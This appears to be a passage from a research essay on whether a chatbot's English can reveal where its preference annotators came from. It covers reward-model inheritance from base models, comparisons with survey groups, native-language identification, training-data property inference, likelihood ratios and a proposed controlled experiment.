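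Even a clear preference for one spelling could have another cause. If one model uses British spelling more often and also gives better answers, annotators will seem to prefer the spelling. To check for this, the researcher could compare only answers from the same model, or change the spelling in an otherwise identical answer and ask annotators to choose again. A preference for British forms that remained after these checks would suggest annotators with a British-style education, who might live in Lagos, Delhi or Leeds. A result of 50% would be harder to interpret, because it could equally come from annotators who don't care about spelling or from a mix of Nigerians and Americans with opposite preferences.

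Nayeem and Rafiei don't report this comparison, and no other published study appears to have made it for American and British English. But Peng and colleagues have compared chosen and rejected answers in this way for the "not X, but Y" pattern, and Kou and colleagues have done so for African American English.

Two other projects are similar. *DiaLLM* uses an extreme, artificial version of the contrast, in which each chosen answer is a dialect version of a rejected answer in standard English. The developers first trained their models on about 20 million tokens of text from 18 varieties of English, reasoning that preference tuning can't introduce dialect that a model doesn't already know. Models already know both "colour" and "color", so a preference between them could take effect without this step. *Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs* reports a small Stanford experiment that tuned some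 models on American annotators' choices and others on British annotators' choices. A classifier could barely tell the two groups of models apart (52.67% accuracy, against 50% for guessing), but spelling was not among its listed features.

Some of the data for a test are already public. In Community Alignment, a researcher could look for English prompts where both Indians and Americans chose between a British-spelled answer and an American-spelled one. If the Indians picked the British spelling more often, that would be the first direct evidence that spelling preferences depend on where annotators come from. Anthropic's comparisons could serve as a check, since they should show no preference for British forms.

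## What a reward model takes from its base model

Developers usually turn a language model into a reward model by replacing only its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. The rest of the model keeps what it learned about words from web text, so it can score "color" above "colour" even if its preference data favour neither spelling.

Christian and colleagues measured the effect of this earlier learning by training reward models from different models on the same preference data. They use "base model" for any model that a reward model starts from, including versions that Meta or Google had already tuned to follow instructions. "Starting model" is a clearer name, because other annotators may already have influenced a tuned version.

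### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Their method, exhaustive token search, comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the whole answer, then ranked the tokens by score. This takes about 128,000 scores for a model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. Because every token is scored, the result doesn't depend on which answers a researcher thought of testing. Different reward models score on different scales, so the researchers compared token rankings rather than the scores themselves.

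One developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, and the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest.

Even for these one-word answers, the score depends on style as well as meaning. In the Llama-based model, "freedom" scored 1.08 points above "love" but only 0.11 above "LOVE", so capitalizing "love" raised the score almost as much as replacing it with "freedom". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would choose "freedom" over "love" 75% of the time, but over "LOVE" only 53% of the time.

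A low score doesn't show that annotators disliked a word. The Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" below nearly every fragment of computer code. The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear unusually often in unsafe or rejected answers, and that training therefore lowers their scores in every context. Training could lower a dialect word's score in the same way if the word occurred mostly in answers that annotators rejected for other reasons.

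The base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similarly the ten reward models ranked tokens. But similarity also depended on how well the models did on RewardBench, the standard test set. In an analysis that included both, the base model had a coefficient of 0.05, against 0.69 for the RewardBench ranking. Comparing existing reward models therefore couldn't show how much they had inherited from their base models.

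### Words of agency and words of communion

In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the prompt, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They again tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They scored nouns from a psychologists' dictionary of words for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion, instead of the whole vocabulary. Agency covers pursuing one's own goals, with words like "freedom", "success" and "skills". Communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "friends".

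When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models, which ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, a little below the conventional threshold of 0.5 for a medium effect.

These preferences are relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words in both families. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

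On a second dictionary, of moral terms, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based models did, both when asked for the best thing and when asked for the worst. This is harder to read as a difference in values, because approval of authority can't explain both results. Each family may score some words higher whatever the question, which would be a difference in vocabulary. If so, this result matters more for studying a model's English than the difference between freedom and love.

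### The same difference before any annotation

The ten reward models also differed in size and preference data, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to 82 nouns. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the tuned and base versions. No annotator had compared answers for the base models, so annotators can't have been the original cause of the difference.

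The researchers then treated the tuned Llama as if it were Gemma after preference tuning, and calculated the reward that would have turned one into the other. In principle this is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, as with DPO's implicit reward. In practice, tokens that neither model would ever produce can have enormous ratios. The researchers therefore weighted each ratio by the token's average probability:

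$$\text{score} = \frac{p + q}{2} \times (\log q - \log p)$$

Here *p* is the token's probability in Gemma and *q* is its probability in Llama. Suppose a stray symbol has a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama, while "Freedom" has a probability of 10% in Gemma and 60% in Llama. The plain log ratio is 6.9 for the symbol and 1.8 for "Freedom". After weighting, the score is about 0.000003 for the symbol and 0.63 for "Freedom".

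They checked the measure on a case with a known answer. They trained a copy of Gemma to respond to such prompts with ten specific words, including "obedience" and "hierarchy", then compared it with the original. When the test used the same chat format as the training, the measure ranked those ten words highest.

Between the real Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 shared tokens. The lowest score, and so the largest difference on Gemma's side, was for the pair of asterisks that marks bold text. "Love" scored second lowest. The difference for the asterisks almost disappeared in comparisons with larger Gemma models, but the difference for "Love" remained. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

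### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B to see whether preference data would erase the difference. They trained both models in each pair on the same comparisons with the same settings. They used one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a much larger one.

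Training on the 77,000 preference comparisons moved the two models towards each other at first, but the gap between them then stayed about the same for the last two-thirds of training. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy".

Closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That threshold is approximate, since the published results include only one model for each combination of base model and amount of data. It also doesn't hold for every base model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two after 106,000 comparisons.

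Another developer's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed greatly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method was designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, and may also have preserved its biases.

These numbers are a problem for datasets that record who made each choice. A reward model trained only on the English choices of Community Alignment's Indian annotators would have far fewer than 100,000 comparisons, so it could keep much of its base model's bias.

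### Subtracting the starting model's share

Suppose two reward models are trained on the same comparisons, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma. The Llama-based model scores an answer with "purchase" 0.5 higher than the same answer with "buy", while the Gemma-based model scores it only 0.1 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first gap implies that annotators chose "purchase" 62% of the time, and the second implies 52%. Both figures can't be right, because the annotators were the same. Neither is good evidence of the annotators' preferences until a researcher has removed the base model's effect on the scores.

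To separate the annotators' influence from the base model's, the researcher can train two reward models from the same base model, using equal amounts of data from two known groups. If "purchase" leads by 0.5 after training on Filipinos' choices and by 0.4 after training on Americans', only the difference of 0.1 can reflect the groups. The amounts must be equal because the share inherited from the base model shrinks as preference data grow. The researcher can't just subtract a score from before training, because the part of the model that produces scores normally starts with random values.

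Inheritance also makes it harder to work back from a finished chatbot to its annotators. Pretraining bias can reach the chatbot through both its SFT model and its reward model, and comparing the chatbot with its SFT model removes only the bias from the SFT model. Even a researcher who has the SFT model and can recover the reward will therefore get one that contains whatever the reward model inherited.

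Christian and colleagues measured values in single words, not register or dialect. They write that preference tuning deals effectively with style and tone. If that is right, a reward model might keep less of its starting model's English than of its values, but they didn't test this. Yang's results suggest otherwise, since the gap between standard and African American English reversed when the Allen Institute's developers used a different starting model. The 2025 study also found that reward models overvalue common tokens. Standard forms are usually more common than dialect forms, so they could score higher even if annotators had no preference for them.

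### Comparing reward models with survey groups

Elle instead asked whose opinions reward models share. The study tested seven public reward models, mostly in 2024, and relied partly on the OpinionQA dataset. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center surveys of US adults in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Elle used 493 of its multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups.

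Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages with the exponential function, so that they could be compared with the percentages of people who gave each answer. For questions whose answers have a natural order, such as "very good" to "very bad", the agreement on one question is

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} |M_k - G_k|$$

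where *N* is the number of answers, *M*ₖ is the reward model's total share for the first *k* answers and *G*ₖ is the group's. A result of 1 is a perfect match. This invented example has a reward model that gives all four answers the same score:

| | Very good | Good | Bad | Very bad | Agreement with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |
| Group A | 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.95 |
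| Group B | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.73 |

A reward model's agreement with people in general depended mainly on which model it was. On the PRISM dataset, overall agreement ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for a model from the volunteer project OpenAssistant. Part of this range could come from the scale of the scores. Scores of 1 and 0 for two answers convert to 73% and 27%, while scores of 0.1 and 0 convert to 52% and 48%, although the preferred answer is the same. Scale varies greatly between reward models, with score variances from less than 0.001 to about 12 in the 2025 token study.

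The order of the groups was more consistent across reward models. If one model agreed more with poorer people than richer people, the others usually did too. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Overall, the models agreed best with people from the American South with less formal education.

That headline combines two of the categories on which the models agreed least:

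| Category | Average rank correlation between reward models |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Region of the United States | 0.45 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

Elle's finding is therefore firmer for people earning less than $30,000, who ranked near the top, than for Southerners or people with little schooling.

### Who annotated for these reward models

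No documented group of annotators fits the description. OpenAssistant released three of the seven reward models. According to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), the project's volunteers ranked answers that other volunteers had written. Among contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% were male, the median age was 26 and education varied widely. The data was mainly in English and Spanish, with Spanish prominent because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project.

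Beaver's annotators were probably in China. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which introduced the model, reports that a local annotation firm recruited about 200 candidates, 70 of whom passed the assessment. The paper's annotation guides drew on those for *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset from a project at Peking University. The BeaverTails annotators had all passed the College English Test, an exam for Chinese university students.

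Two more of the seven, Starling's reward model and UltraRM, relied heavily on GPT-4's judgments. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that UltraRM was trained on a mixture of the UltraFeedback dataset and several open datasets. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that GPT-4 assessed 255,864 answers for the UltraFeedback dataset.

Anthropic's 2022 annotators at least lived in the United States, but Chalkidis notes that most had a university degree. Some Southerners without degrees may have worked on one of these datasets, but if the match revealed the annotators' origin, they would have to have dominated all of them, which is very unlikely.

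### A match without a common origin

OpinionQA contains only American groups, so the comparison with it could only have produced an American match. If every annotator had lived in Manila, the closest match would still have been some group of Americans. The closest match in a comparison is the annotators' own group only if the comparison includes that group and nothing else makes another group look closer.

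A group can look closer to a reward model because its answers are evenly spread. In the invented example, a reward model with no opinion agreed far better with Group A than with Group B for this reason. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found this effect in practice in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 language models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. The models tended to pick whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the answers, the base models gave every answer nearly the same probability. The tuned models' responses varied more but were still closer to equal shares than to the census results.

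Models therefore seemed to agree most with whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. In the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA, these included political moderates and people with low incomes. Elle's reward models also agreed well with people on low incomes and poorly with those at the political extremes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't test reward models, and Elle scored written-out answers rather than letters, so the bias towards A may not apply. Elle also found that changing the format and order of the answers didn't alter a reward model's ranking, though that check covered only one question. But any reward model with closely bunched scores would still appear to agree with the groups whose answers are most evenly spread.

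Elle's reward models could also have inherited the match from their base models. The base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested agreed most with people who had lower incomes and less education, perhaps because the models had all learned from similar web text. Elle's reward models resemble those base models more than OpenAI's tuned models, whose opinions leaned towards those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people.

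The lean in OpenAI's models is the best evidence that a model resembles a group because that group annotated its data, since most of the InstructGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's survey had degrees. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but don't conclude that their method identified the annotators, because OpenAI hasn't published the data or named the annotators for its commercial models. The differences were also small. For text-davinci-003, agreement was 0.708 with people earning at least $100,000 and 0.692 with those earning less than $30,000.

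A model can resemble its annotators without having learned the resemblance from them. For example, OpenAI's models agreed poorly with people over 65, and almost none of the InstructGPT annotators were that old. But the base models also agreed poorly with that age group, before any annotator had compared answers. Putting Elle's 493 questions to the seven starting models would show whether the match with low-income Southerners also existed before training on annotators' comparisons.

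## How reliably a population can be inferred from a model's text

A reward model can resemble people who had no part in training it, so experiments with known groups of annotators give better evidence than resemblance alone. In these experiments, researchers tune a separate copy of the same model on each group's feedback and check whether the copies behave differently.

### Models trained on known groups

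Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five chatbot answers to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The researchers then used DPO to tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o mini scored the tuned models' answers on scales from 0 to 1. Averaged over the seven models, the differences were:

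| Groups compared | Trait | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

The *p* value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Only 138 participants were Black, so they gave at most about 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The make-up of a group of annotators can therefore have a detectable effect on a model, even with little data.

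The differences did not spread to the other trait tested. Models tuned on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from models tuned on men's, and models tuned on women's and men's ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity. The researchers did not measure register or dialect, so the experiment shows a trace of the participants only in the traits they rated.

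In all three comparisons, the models tuned on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women tended to rate the same answers as more toxic than men did, and the models tuned on their ratings were less toxic. Liberal and White participants gave lower ratings for emotional awareness than conservative and Black participants, yet the models tuned on their ratings showed more of it. A model's text seems to reflect how strictly its raters judged, and many different groups could be equally strict, so an unusually polite chatbot would not be enough to conclude that women had rated its answers.

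How the researchers processed the ratings affected toxicity more than the participants' gender did. Tuning on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the original models, while tuning on the majority view of each answer lowered it by 0.158. That gap of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between women and men. Someone who didn't know how a developer had handled disagreements between annotators could easily mistake the effect of that choice for the effect of using different annotators.

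The differences are also hard to detect in a single model. A *p* value of 0.002 implies a standard error of about 0.011 for the average over seven models. If all seven were equally informative, the standard error for one would be about 0.03, nearly as large as the gap of 0.035 between women and men. An investigator usually has only one chatbot and no copy tuned on another group's ratings to compare it with.

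Country is the trait that matters most for the claim about Nigerian annotators. After allowing for age, gender, politics and ethnicity, Ali and colleagues found that living in Germany rather than the United States did not significantly predict any of the five kinds of rating, even though the German participants read translated answers.

### Identifying a writer's native language

Inferring a population from a text is much easier when one person wrote the text. Researchers have long studied native language identification, which means recognising a writer's first language from their writing in another language. A common test is TOEFL11, a collection of 12,100 English essays by learners with 11 first languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The essays average 348 words, according to *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (2024). In *Native Language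 Identification with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 identified the right language for 91.7% of the test essays, compared with 9% for guessing.

That accuracy depends on the conditions of the test. The essays were by English learners, who make mistakes typical of their first language. GPT-4 also had to choose from 11 first languages, which didn't include Polish, so it would have mislabeled any essay by a Polish speaker. Earlier classifiers were much less accurate on texts from a different collection than the one they were trained on.

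Fluent academic prose contains fewer clues to the writer's first language, and writing tools seem to have removed some of them. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained a classifier on 1,600 scientific abstracts and tested it on abstracts about language technology. It chose among American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

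| Publication date | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% |
| 2016–2022 | 65.0% |
| 2023–2025 | 63.3% |

Most of the fall came before people could write with ChatGPT. Utami and Sasano link it to the better machine translation that became available around 2016. The later fall, from 65.0% to 63.3%, is small enough to be chance. The change also varied by language, with Japanese writers becoming much harder to identify and Chinese writers barely harder. The researchers inferred the writers' languages from their names and institutions, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

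Rewriting by a language model had a much larger effect. When GPT-4o revised the abstracts from 2015 and earlier, the classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 48%. It recognised only 11% of the British abstracts, down from 56%, and only about a third of the revised abstracts it labelled American were by Americans. A chatbot's revisions can therefore hide the background of the person who wrote the original text.

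### Estimating what a model learned from

Researchers can sometimes recover facts about a model's training data from the text the model writes. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained medical chatbots on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors. They set the share of female patients at 30%, 50% or 70%, then tried to recover it from what each chatbot wrote.

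Estimating the share of female patients was easy when a model had learned to write both sides of the conversation. The researchers had the model generate thousands of conversations and counted the female patients in them. For models built on Llama 3, the estimates were off by about 1 percentage point on average.

The same method often failed when a model had learned to write only the doctor's answers. For a model built on the original Llama and trained on 30% female patients, the estimate was off by 36.5 points. A share can't be negative, so the estimate must have been too high, at about 66%. The base model's share before any medical training was 64%, so the researchers had mostly measured the base model.

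The researchers got better results by training control models. They tuned at least 35 copies of the same base model on conversations with known shares of female patients, from 20% to 80%, and recorded how often each copy used certain words, such as "ovaries". They then trained a program to estimate the share from these frequencies. For the chatbots that wrote only answers, this usually reduced the error to between 7 and 11 percentage points.

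The control models had to start from the same base model as the chatbot being studied. When the researchers used controls built on Llama 3 to study a chatbot built on the original Llama, the error for both the 30% and the 70% shares rose from about 7 percentage points to 20, the same error as answering "50%" every time. Outsiders who study a commercial chatbot rarely have its base model. They would also need to imitate its training procedure and find similar data, which these researchers could do.

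Later tuning can hide such traces. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, 2026) used preference tuning to move a chatbot's output towards a share they chose, so that its text no longer revealed the true share. Tuning a chatbot for other reasons could blur a trace unintentionally.

### Why annotators are harder to trace than writers

Words like "ovaries" in the training text can indicate a female patient, and habits of grammar can indicate a Japanese author. Annotators who only choose between answers don't add any words of their own to the text.

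An essay also has one author, whereas a reward model combines many people's choices and hides their disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models scored two answers about as far apart when annotators disagreed about them as when everyone agreed.

Shared guidelines make different groups of annotators choose more alike. Suppose that, without guidelines, Nigerians would choose the more formal of two answers 60% of the time and Americans 50%. If the guidelines determine the choice in four out of five comparisons, annotators follow their own taste only in the fifth, and the difference between the groups shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller difference, a researcher would need about 9,800 comparisons from each group instead of about 390. This calculation assumes access to the annotators' choices, which companies seldom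 publish.

Demographic background may also be a weak guide to individual judgments, in which case a rating reveals little about the annotator's background. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, who tuned a Llama model to predict individual annotators' ratings. Including descriptions of the annotators' demographics did not improve the model's predictions.

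The group a model most resembles can also differ between models. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' content moderation judgments with those of annotators from different backgrounds. By its measure, a small Llama model was closest to men aged 30 to 50 and to people from the Indian cultural sphere, while a small Qwen model was closest to men aged 18 to 30 and to people from Arab cultures.

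### The likelihood ratio

Forensic linguists face a similar problem when a court asks whether a suspect wrote an anonymous letter. A resemblance between the letter and the suspect's emails means little if thousands of other people write the same way. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes the standard solution, which is to compare how probable the evidence would be under two competing explanations:

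$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

*H*₁ and *H*₂ are the explanations (for example, that the suspect wrote the letter and that someone else did), and *E* is the evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 means the evidence is ten times as probable under the first explanation as under the second, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence favors neither. Multiplying the ratio by the odds before seeing the evidence gives the odds afterwards. The linguist's job is to estimate the ratio, while the earlier odds depend on everything else known about the case.

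The same calculation shows how little a typical feature of a chatbot's English reveals. Suppose a chatbot avoids contractions, and there are three possible explanations, all equally likely at first. Its annotators were Nigerian, its annotators were Filipino, or its developer used formal example answers in supervised fine-tuning. The probabilities of avoiding contractions in this example are invented:

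| Explanation | Before | Probability of the feature | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian annotators | 33% | 0.8 | 36% |
| Philippine annotators | 33% | 0.7 | 32% |
| Formal example answers | 33% | 0.7 | 32% |

$$P(\text{Nigerian} \mid \text{feature}) = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7} \approx 0.36$$

Finding the feature in the chatbot's text makes Nigerian annotators the most probable of the three explanations, but it raises their probability by only 3 percentage points because the feature is almost as likely under the other two. The likelihood ratio between Nigerian annotators and either alternative is 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14.

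Several weak clues can add up if they are independent. Ten features with a likelihood ratio of 1.14 each would have a combined ratio of about 3.8, raising the probability that the annotators were Nigerian to 66%. But features of English are seldom independent, as Biber's dimensions show. If formality explains all ten features, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability stays close to 36%.

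A rare expression can be much stronger evidence than a common habit. Suppose a distinctively Nigerian phrase had a 5% chance of appearing in the chatbot's answers if its annotators were Nigerian, and a 0.1% chance under each other explanation. Finding it would raise the probability of Nigerian annotators from 33% to 96%. But even if the annotators were Nigerian, the phrase would be absent 95% of the time.

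Nobody has measured these probabilities for real chatbots. For instance, we can't convert Chooi's finding that Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English into a likelihood ratio without knowing how often a model would move that way if it had only become more formal. Any ratio would also have to be well calibrated, as forensic work requires (*Self-Calibrating Neural-Probabilistic Model for Authorship Verification Under Covariate Shift*, 2021). In tests with known answers, a ratio of 10 should come up ten times as often when the first explanation is true as when the second is.

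### Checks on a claim about annotators

A credible claim to have identified a model's annotators from its English would need at least five checks:

| Check | What the researcher does | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer test | Tries the method on models whose annotators are on record | Relying on a method that doesn't work |
| Matched corpora | Compares the model with texts of the same registers and subjects from each country | Mistaking formality or subject matter for nationality |
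| Base-model control | Takes the same measurements on the base and SFT models | Crediting annotators with habits the model already had |
| Unaffected population | Includes a country whose people did not annotate for the model | Mistaking a general shift for a shift towards one country |
| Error rates | Reports how often the method names the right country and how often a wrong one | Trusting one striking result too much |

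Chooi's study has a base-model control but lacks the other four.

Measuring a method's error rate requires many test models. Suppose a method is tested on 20 models without Nigerian annotators and never wrongly identifies Nigeria. A method that made this error 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting the same result. To rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, a researcher would need to test 59 such models with no errors. Very few models have annotators whose countries are on record, so most of the test models would have to be trained for the purpose.

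Even a method with good error rates can mislead if the suspected population was unlikely to begin with. Suppose a method gives a positive result for 80% of models with Nigerian annotators and 10% of other models, a likelihood ratio of 8. If the probability that a model had Nigerian annotators was one in three before the test, a positive result raises it to 80%. If Nigeria was only one of 20 equally likely countries, the same result raises the probability from 5% to about 30%, so the annotators were still probably from somewhere else.

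### A decisive experiment

A direct test would vary only the annotators. Researchers would use supervised fine-tuning to train one open base model on one set of example answers, then have it write 20,000 pairs of answers. In many pairs, the two answers would say the same thing in different registers, spellings or dialects, so that annotators could show which English they prefer. Groups of annotators in Nigeria, Kenya, India, the Philippines and the United States would then all judge the same pairs.

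Each country would need several separate groups of annotators, because one group might have unusual tastes by chance. With four groups in each of five countries, the researchers would train 20 reward models with identical settings and use each to tune a chatbot. Differences between the four Nigerian models would show how much variation comes from individual annotators, and a difference between countries would count as evidence only if it was clearly larger than that variation. All 20 models would start from the same base model, so its preferences could not explain a difference between countries.

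In each country, half the groups could follow a developer's typical guidelines while the other half chose freely, as PRISM's participants did. Comparing the two halves would show how much of any national difference remains when annotators follow such guidelines.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) repeatedly trained reward models on different parts of PRISM and Community Alignment, then compared how well the models predicted a choice when it was in their training data and when it was not. In PRISM, where 21 models wrote the answers, the model that wrote each answer had the strongest influence on these predictions. Annotators' traits had only a modest influence. If groups in different countries judged answers from different models, a researcher could wrongly attribute a preference for one model's style to the annotators' country.

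The groups must also join in the same way and at the same time. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with no more than a secondary education. Almost all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the gap may not be an effect of schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between them and the other annotators in English proficiency or in the subjects they discussed, and considered the recruitment wave the most significant difference. If an experiment hired Nigerians through one company in March and Filipinos through another in June, an effect of recruitment could similarly look like an effect of nationality.

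The analysts should not know which country each model belongs to, or how many models each country has. They would commit to a method in advance and give a probability for every country. They would first see only the chatbots' text, as an outsider would, and then get the reward models too. Guessing would match about four of the 20 models to the right country, and would match eight or more only about 3% of the time.

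If the analysts failed even with the reward models, claims based on a commercial chatbot's prose would have little support. Success would show that tracing is possible under ideal conditions, but probably not how well it works on commercial models, whose developers can change the base model, example answers and guidelines along with the annotators. The experiment would be expensive but feasible. It would need 400,000 comparisons, about 1.7 times as many as Community Alignment contains. At that project's median of 67 comparisons per person, this would take roughly 6,000 people.

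No published study appears to have tested how reliably a population can be inferred from a model's text. Ali and colleagues had all participants rate answers from the same pool and tuned the same seven models on each group's ratings, but did not tune separate models for Americans and Germans. The small Stanford experiment that tuned models on American and British choices found almost no difference in the models' text.

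The closest study on the reward model's side is *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tuned a separate copy of an OpenAssistant reward model on the PRISM choices of participants from each of seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They tested each copy on choices by other people from the same country. Average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1% after tuning, though for South Africa it fell from 64.1% to 61.8%. A version of the method that gave less weight to choices that strongly conflicted with the original model's scores reached 63.4%.

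These gains might not come from national taste. Each copy was compared with a reward model that had not been tuned on PRISM, so the copy could have improved just by learning what people want from PRISM's short conversations. Participants also wrote their own prompts and saw different answers, so the Chilean and Canadian copies could differ because of what people asked about. A researcher could learn more by testing all seven copies on every country's choices. If each copy predicted its own country's choices best, the reward models would contain some trace of where their annotators lived, though that trace could come from the topics annotators asked about rather than their English.
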